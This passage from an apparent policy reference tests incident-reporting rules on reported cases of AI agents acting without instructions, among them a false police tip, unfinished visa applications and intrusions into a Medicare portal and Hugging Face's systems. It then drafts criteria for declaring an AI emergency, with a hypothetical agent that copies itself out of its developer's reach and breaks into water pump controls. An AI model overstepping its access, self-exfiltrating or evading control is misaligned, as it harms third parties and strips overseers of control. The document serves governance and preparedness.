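The visa applications did little harm either. All 20 were incomplete, so the State Department never processed them (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). Nineteen of them may have gone unreported for more than 13 months. PJ Media, an opinion site, dates those to August 2025, but TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report, gives the month without a year.

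Shorter deadlines would have removed only part of these delays. The table is based on the assumptions that the deadline runs from discovery and that the developer meets it on the last day.

| Incident | Actual wait | Wait with a 15-day deadline | Wait with a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 84 days | 70 days | 58 days |
| False murder tip | 81 days | 81 days | 75 days |

Earlier discovery would have saved more time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found the false tip after widening its search of old records. Neither company was looking for such events when they happened. Others may remain undiscovered, so the recorded delays may understate how long these events usually go unnoticed. OpenAI has also disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission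 and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's Russian report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

### The triggers applied to two incidents

The Medicare breach and the false murder tip are useful to test together because the first was a real intrusion and the second did almost no harm. The results below use public facts. Two of the triggers date from October 2026, after both incidents, so applying them here is a backtest.

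| Trigger | Medicare portal | False murder tip |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unmet | Unmet |
| EU definition of a serious incident | Probably unmet | Probably unmet |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear | Unmet |
| US agencies' definition of a control incident | Probably met | Unclear |
| White House demand | Unclear | Met |
| Gomez criteria, incident assessed alone | Probably an alert | Discard |
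| Gomez criteria, assessed with related incidents | Escalate | Probably escalate |

Under SB 53, only the exception for deceptive models could apply, because nobody was hurt in either incident. The false tip could have misled the police, but there is no report that either model deceived its developer. The EU's definition also requires kinds of harm that neither incident is known to have caused. Under the Code of Practice, the Medicare breach would count if an intrusion that exposed no patient records is "serious", but the Code gives no measure of seriousness.

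The federal agencies' definition fits the Medicare breach better, because it covers agents that overstep the operator's controls even if they do no harm. But the action must be "significant", and a tip that never got past a spam filter may not be.

The White House demand was partly a response to the false tip, so it clearly covers that kind of incident. The White House also told companies to notify those affected, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. SB 53 does not require this. It is unclear whether an American company would have to report a breach that affected only a foreign government, so none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia.

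Criterion 3 of the Gomez criteria is already hard to apply to the Medicare breach. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agent down, but for about 55 days it didn't know there was anything to stop. If a "confirmed ability" to intervene includes noticing the problem, the breach should have escalated at once. If it doesn't, the breach caused too little harm to escalate on its own, but it could still lead to an alert under criterion 8 because a similar intrusion into a system with patient records might be severe.

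Grouping the Hugging Face attack with the Medicare breach changes the result. The attack began 23 days after the breach, and in both cases OpenAI's agents broke into an outside organisation's systems. Together the incidents harmed organisations in two countries, which is enough to meet criterion 6. OpenAI knew about both by 12 August, so the criteria would have called for escalation 29 days before it told Australia. This is the best argument for the criteria in this exercise, because two intrusions within a month are much more worrying than either alone.

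The same rule would probably add the false tip to the cluster, because the tip came 30 days after the Medicare breach and the limit is 90 days when different models behave alike. Whether the models behaved alike depends on how broadly assessors describe the behaviour. "Breaking into a computer system" excludes the tip, but "acting on an outside website without instructions" includes it, along with many trivial errors. Each new error would also extend the time limit for the next, so a cluster defined that broadly might never end.

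## Drafting criteria for an international AI emergency

Criteria for declaring an AI emergency can group incidents so loosely that the emergency never ends, or demand proof of harm and so may never allow one to be declared. Apart from the one by Gomez and colleagues, the main published proposals describe what should happen in an AI emergency but mostly leave governments to set the thresholds for declaring one.

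### The published proposals

Truby, a legal scholar, offers the fullest definition in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that is caused by AI, risks severe harm across borders, and is more than any single country could cope with. He would also include events in which AI is only one of several plausible causes, because an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage at first. He wants governments to agree on triggers and a severity scale, name a coordinator within the UN, and each maintain a 24-hour contact point.

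Two parts of this definition would cause trouble. WHO's committees have never managed to define "extraordinary" precisely. And "any single country" could mean the country in difficulty or every country. On the second reading, a failure that ruined a small state would not count if the United States could have coped with it.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding agreement on advanced AI is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so governments should draft agreements now and keep them ready. Their model is a 2016 international agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases, for which an American-led draft had existed for years. Each AI agreement would have a fixed core and modular parts that states could adapt to the crisis. Domestically, governments would have emergency powers that take effect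 automatically under pre-defined conditions, within limits set by courts.

Truby is mainly concerned with the first hours of an emergency, and Wilkinson and colleagues with the rules that states might adopt afterwards. These aims need different evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable and the harm falls on all the major powers, and that arguments over the origin of COVID-19 made such rules harder to establish. Officials trying to contain an incident can't wait until the problem is undeniable or its origin is settled.

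Other proposals are for action before anything has gone wrong. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) want Chinese regulators to make developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. They define a catastrophe as dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, but they use this definition to describe what to prevent, not as a trigger. China's official guidelines for generative AI already sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

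*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to argue before release that its model is safe for national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering the event. This would catch many near misses, but it would require few reports from a developer that claimed little in its argument.

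*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI system is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". The distinction matters for criteria because a declaration's usefulness depends on the response it starts. If nobody can shut the system down, the remaining option is to protect whatever it might attack, and most of that work has to be done before the declaration.

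Research institutes have concentrated on the arrangements surrounding a declaration. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection of model weights, among other measures. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* argues that "reporting is not response" and that no American federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Future Society has also proposed six pillars of shared infrastructure for incidents, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes expert discussions that it based on the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting incidents.

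### An illustrative draft

The draft below is this reference's own illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. In the draft, "serious harm" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from a cause that has reached or could reach a second country.

Clause 1 sets three tiers and what each one starts.

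| Tier | What it starts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Watch (confidential) | The Secretariat informs every state's contact point. Developers preserve their logs and answer questions within six hours. | An event listed in clause 2 or 3 |
| Alert (public) | Developers cut the suspected system's access to outside computers. Operators of essential services disconnect exposed equipment. | At least a 5% chance that AI will cause serious harm |
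| Emergency (public) | Developers suspend the suspected system. States lend specialists and release an agreed fund. | At least a 25% chance |

The remaining clauses are:

2. **Events that count without proof of harm.** A Watch begins if someone steals the weights of a model on the Panel's current list of dangerous models; if an AI system is running on computers from which its developer can't remove it; if an AI system has given someone expert help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or if an AI system has entered, without permission, equipment that controls electricity, water, hospitals, payments or emergency calls.
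3. **Measured harm.** A Watch also begins if AI is a plausible cause of related incidents that together have caused ten deaths or serious injuries, $50 million of damage, or the loss of an essential service to 100,000 people for six hours. Incidents are related if they share a model, a software component or a method, and began within 30 days of the first. Harm in one country is enough if another country uses the same system.
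4. **Suspected AI involvement.** The Panel estimates the chance of serious harm, then the chance that AI would be its cause, and multiplies them. Measures that work whatever the cause need only the first figure. If anyone withholds information, the Panel makes its estimate without it and says who withheld it.
5. **Decisions.** A duty officer opens a Watch within one hour of a credible report from any source. A Panel of nine experts, none of whom works for the developer or a government involved, gives its estimate within six hours. The head of the Secretariat decides within one more hour and may depart from the thresholds, with written reasons. Within 24 hours of an Alert or Emergency, the Secretariat publishes the Panel's estimates, the number of members on each side and the reasons of those who disagreed, without names.
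6. **Lapse.** A Watch lapses after seven days, an Alert after three and an Emergency after 14. To renew an Alert or Emergency, the Panel must put the chance of serious harm from AI at no less than half the original threshold. To renew a Watch, it must give reasons.
7. **Review.** The Secretariat reviews the criteria every six months, and within 60 days of the end of any Alert or Emergency, and logs every change. New wording applies to an open case only from its next renewal.

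The thresholds in clause 1 come from the cost-loss rule. Assuming an Alert adds $200 million to the cost of a Watch and prevents another $4 billion of harm in a real emergency, it is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above 5%. An Emergency adds another $1 billion and prevents another $4 billion, so its threshold is 25%. A Watch costs $5 million and prevents $1 billion, so its threshold would be 0.5%. Nobody could estimate so small a probability in an hour, so clauses 2 and 3 list events instead.

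Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to start automatically. The draft allows that only for the Watch, the lowest level, where a mistake would do little harm. The World Bank's pandemic insurance shows the risk of automatic rules at the top of the scale, and WHO's long delay over Ebola in 2018–19 shows the risk of leaving everything to a committee. The draft therefore uses a fixed list for the lowest level, estimates for the levels above it, and short deadlines.

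Truby would put the whole system in the UN, because the UN includes countries without advanced AI and has more legitimacy than an alliance. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that consensus-based bodies can move fast enough, and favour the network of national AI safety institutes, which already test models together. One could combine the two by placing the Secretariat in the UN and drawing most of the Panel from the institutes, though states without an institute would then depend on experts from other countries.

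Clauses 2 and 3 draw heavily on Gomez and colleagues, with two changes. The draft sets minimum totals, so that two people losing a few dollars in different countries don't qualify. It also groups incidents over a fixed 30 days from the first one, so that each group eventually closes, although a slow campaign could then fail to qualify. The draft excludes standing conditions, such as psychological harm among chatbot users, because they need continuous monitoring.

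### Why the draft names no benchmark

A clause that opens a Watch when any model passes a given score on a given test would soon become outdated. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* gives the results as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, roughly a ninefold increase each year.

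Suppose that at the end of 2024 a drafter had set the trigger at a task-completion time horizon of eight hours, 12 times the best result so far. At that rate of growth, a model would pass it in about 14 months. By May 2026, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Every leading model would by then have passed the eight-hour trigger, and a drafter who had cautiously chosen 24 hours would have had no way to tell whether a model had reached it.

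The dangerous-model list in clause 2 avoids writing a number into the treaty, where it could stay for decades after becoming outdated. The Panel describes the ability it is worried about in words, such as breaking into well-defended systems without help, and decides every six months which tests currently measure it. This reintroduces judgement, and developers will argue about who is on the list, but an outdated list lapses after six months.

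### An incident that proves serious

An AI agent that manages a shipping company's servers copies itself to a rented computer and begins breaking into water pump controls. The number of affected sites doubles every six hours, and the harm eventually averages $20 million per site. Declaring an Alert lengthens the doubling time to 12 hours because operators disconnect their pumps, and declaring an Emergency stops the spread.

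| Hour | What happens | Sites affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent copies itself | 3 | None |
| 10 | The developer finds the copy, can't remove it and reports it | About 10 | None yet |
| 11 | The duty officer applies clause 2 | About 11 | Watch |
| 18 | The Panel estimates 10% × 90% = 9% | 24 | Alert |
| 22 | A town loses its water; engineers suspect a faulty update | About 30 | Alert continues |
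| 30 | A second country reports unexplained logins: 22% × 90% = 20% | 48 | Alert continues |
| 42 | Investigators find the agent in both countries: 80% × 98% = 78% | 96 | Emergency |

The Panel and the Secretariat do not know the site counts, which investigators reconstruct afterwards. The agent reaches 96 sites and causes $20 million of harm at each, or $1.92 billion in total. Without the Alert, it would have reached 384 sites by hour 42 and caused $7.68 billion of harm, so the Alert prevents $5.76 billion of harm.

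At hour 30, waiting another 12 hours before declaring the Emergency was the better decision if the Panel could expect that time to show whether serious harm would occur. The decision turned out badly, and critics would say that the Secretariat should have declared the Emergency at hour 30, which would have held the agent to 48 sites and saved $960 million. But the chance of serious harm was then only 20%. Waiting therefore had an 80% chance of avoiding a needless $1 billion response, worth $800 million on average, and a 20% chance of allowing $960 million of extra harm, an average loss of $192 million.

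The ten hours that passed before anyone noticed the copy are harder to defend. If the developer had found it at hour 4, the Alert would have come six hours sooner and saved about $560 million. Giving the Panel a three-hour deadline instead of a six-hour one would have saved about $300 million. The draft doesn't require developers to look for escaped agents, and this incident is a good reason to add a clause that does.

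### An incident that proves a false alarm

In a hypothetical case, card payments fail in three countries, and about two million people can't buy food or fuel. The affected banks all use the same AI model to block suspected fraud. The failure meets clause 3 once it has lasted six hours.

| Hour | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payments fail | None |
| 7 | The duty officer applies clause 3 | Watch |
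| 14 | The Panel estimates 40% × 30% = 12% | Alert |
| 26 | An anonymous message claims that a runaway agent is responsible: 36% × 50% = 18% | Alert continues |
| 38 | Engineers trace the failure to an expired security certificate | Alert continues |
| 40 | Payments resume and the Secretariat publishes its reasons | Alert ends |

AI had nothing to do with it. The Watch and the Alert cost $205 million, mostly because businesses in many countries had to manage without AI agents for 26 hours. Lost trust may have cost another $225 million. That is 2.5% of the $9 billion in losses that all three tiers prevent, and experiments with false forecasts suggest that the next response would be roughly 2.5% less effective.

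The response still did some good. Distributing cash helps whether or not AI has caused a payment failure, so under clause 4 it depended only on the 40% chance of serious harm. Governments could begin at hour 14 without knowing who or what had caused the failure. The clause also makes it less tempting to exaggerate AI's role to get help started.

Some commentators would gladly accept such false alarms. In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, Friedman writes that he would rather be remembered for a false alarm than be eaten by the wolf. The cost-loss rule supports his position when the response imposes little burden and the potential harm is enormous. But the Secretariat, unlike Friedman, has to issue the next warning, and a false alarm could make that warning less credible.

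### Which clause to change

Four possible changes would have altered the outcome of at least one incident. A plus sign means a higher cost.

| Change | Water pumps | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 2 requires confirmed harm | +$1.92 billion | No change |
| Alert threshold rises from 5% to 15% | +$1.92 billion | −$92 million |
| Emergency threshold falls from 25% to 15% | −$960 million | +$1 billion |
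| Clause 4 requires AI to be the more likely cause | No change | −$200 million |

The first two changes would each have delayed the Alert over the pumps until hour 30. Raising the threshold would have shortened the false Alert over payments by 12 hours, but it would be worthwhile only if there were more than about 20 such false alarms for each incident like the pumps.

Requiring AI to be the more likely cause could delay a declaration. An official who had just lived through both incidents could overlook this risk and would be tempted to adopt the requirement, because the developer of the escaped agent recognised it at hour 10. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack on its systems days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and under the stricter clause a Panel might have waited for OpenAI's finding.

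A better change would make the Alert cheaper when the cause is in doubt. If clause 1 had called for only the affected banks to switch off automatic blocking, at a cost of $20 million, most of the loss would have been avoided. The Panel could still have extended the measures to everyone once the evidence against the model grew stronger.

### Firms may hide incidents

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems, but reporting an incident can scare off customers. Suppose a report costs a company $50 million in lost business, and outsiders discover one hidden incident in five. A company that cares only about money will report an incident only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds $250 million. If confidentiality cuts the loss from a report to $5 million, that threshold falls to $25 million.

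That is the reason for keeping the Watch confidential, but confidentiality has drawbacks. If a Watch never became an Alert, officials in every member state could know of a possible danger for a week or more without the public hearing of it, and with so many contact points, somebody would probably leak the news. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the EU's Code of Practice does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. That protection has fewer drawbacks and is worth copying.

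Clause 5 also accepts reports from anyone, so the time limit can start with a report from a victim, a rival or a researcher. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that third parties monitor the public interfaces of AI systems for unusual behaviour, much as financial regulators monitor markets. Such monitoring would detect problems in a public chatbot more easily than in an experiment inside a laboratory.

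Companies may also exaggerate what their models can do. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argues that developers preparing to go public gain from describing their models as all-powerful. A criterion based on a company's own claims about its model would reward such exaggeration, so most of the draft relies on events instead.

### Rivals may exploit an alarm

In September 2026 President Trump rejected a call to slow AI development because, GZERO Media reports, the United States might lose its lead over China. An Emergency that suspended an American model would raise the same fear, and it would benefit the company's competitors. A hostile government might also report a foreign model on weak evidence, or use an Alert to learn which equipment was vulnerable.

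The draft can reduce these risks. The Panel excludes anyone employed by a government involved. Another clause could apply each measure to every system with the same weakness, whichever company made it, and keep the technical details secret until operators have fixed the weakness. Experts from several countries could also publish a joint finding about the cause, as the UK and the EU did when they attributed a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024.

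None of this would force a powerful state to comply. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China can't accept outside access to its companies' confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty. An Emergency would therefore be a non-binding recommendation, like WHO's. If refusals halved the harm an Emergency prevented without reducing its cost, the right threshold for declaring one would rise from 25% to 50%. Refusals would weaken the Watch and the Alert less, because a country benefits from heeding warnings and disconnecting pumps whatever other countries do.

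### Governments may abuse emergency powers

A government could cite an Alert as grounds for shutting down the internet before an election. Truby argues that extraordinary powers must be lawful, proportionate and open to review, and Wilkinson and colleagues would add judicial limits and strict transparency. None of the measures on the draft's short list restricts what people may say or read, and each tier lapses within two weeks unless the Panel renews it.

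These limits bind the Secretariat but not the governments that use its declaration as an excuse. WHO has the same problem with travel bans. The Secretariat could at least announce that it had not recommended a particular measure, which would help a court or an opposition party challenge that measure. The remaining harm should count against declaring an emergency, and it is a reason to set a higher threshold for the public tiers than the damage to businesses alone would justify.

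### Too few cases exist to calibrate anything

Nobody knows whether events that a panel rated 5% likely would happen 5% of the time, and at such low probabilities even ten false alarms in a row would be very weak evidence of exaggeration. Ten in a row at the Emergency threshold would be much stronger evidence, because they would be about 14 times as likely if the Panel were exaggerating the probability tenfold as if its estimates were accurate. But ten Emergencies might take decades to occur, and a real emergency would look like a false alarm if the response succeeded.

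Minor incidents may be common, however. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. The Panel could practise on minor incidents by forecasting questions that are quickly settled, such as whether a second country will confirm the same intrusion within 24 hours. If it gave each of 200 such events a 10% chance and 35 happened, that would be clear evidence that it was underestimating the danger. Separate panels could also assess the same case files, as national health officials did with fictitious outbreaks, to show how much the answer depends on who is on the panel.

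Skill at forecasting minor incidents may not carry over to catastrophes, which could develop in ways that no minor incident does. The first thresholds will be guesses in any case. Governments that don't set them in advance will have to make the same guesses during an emergency, with less time and no one to check them.
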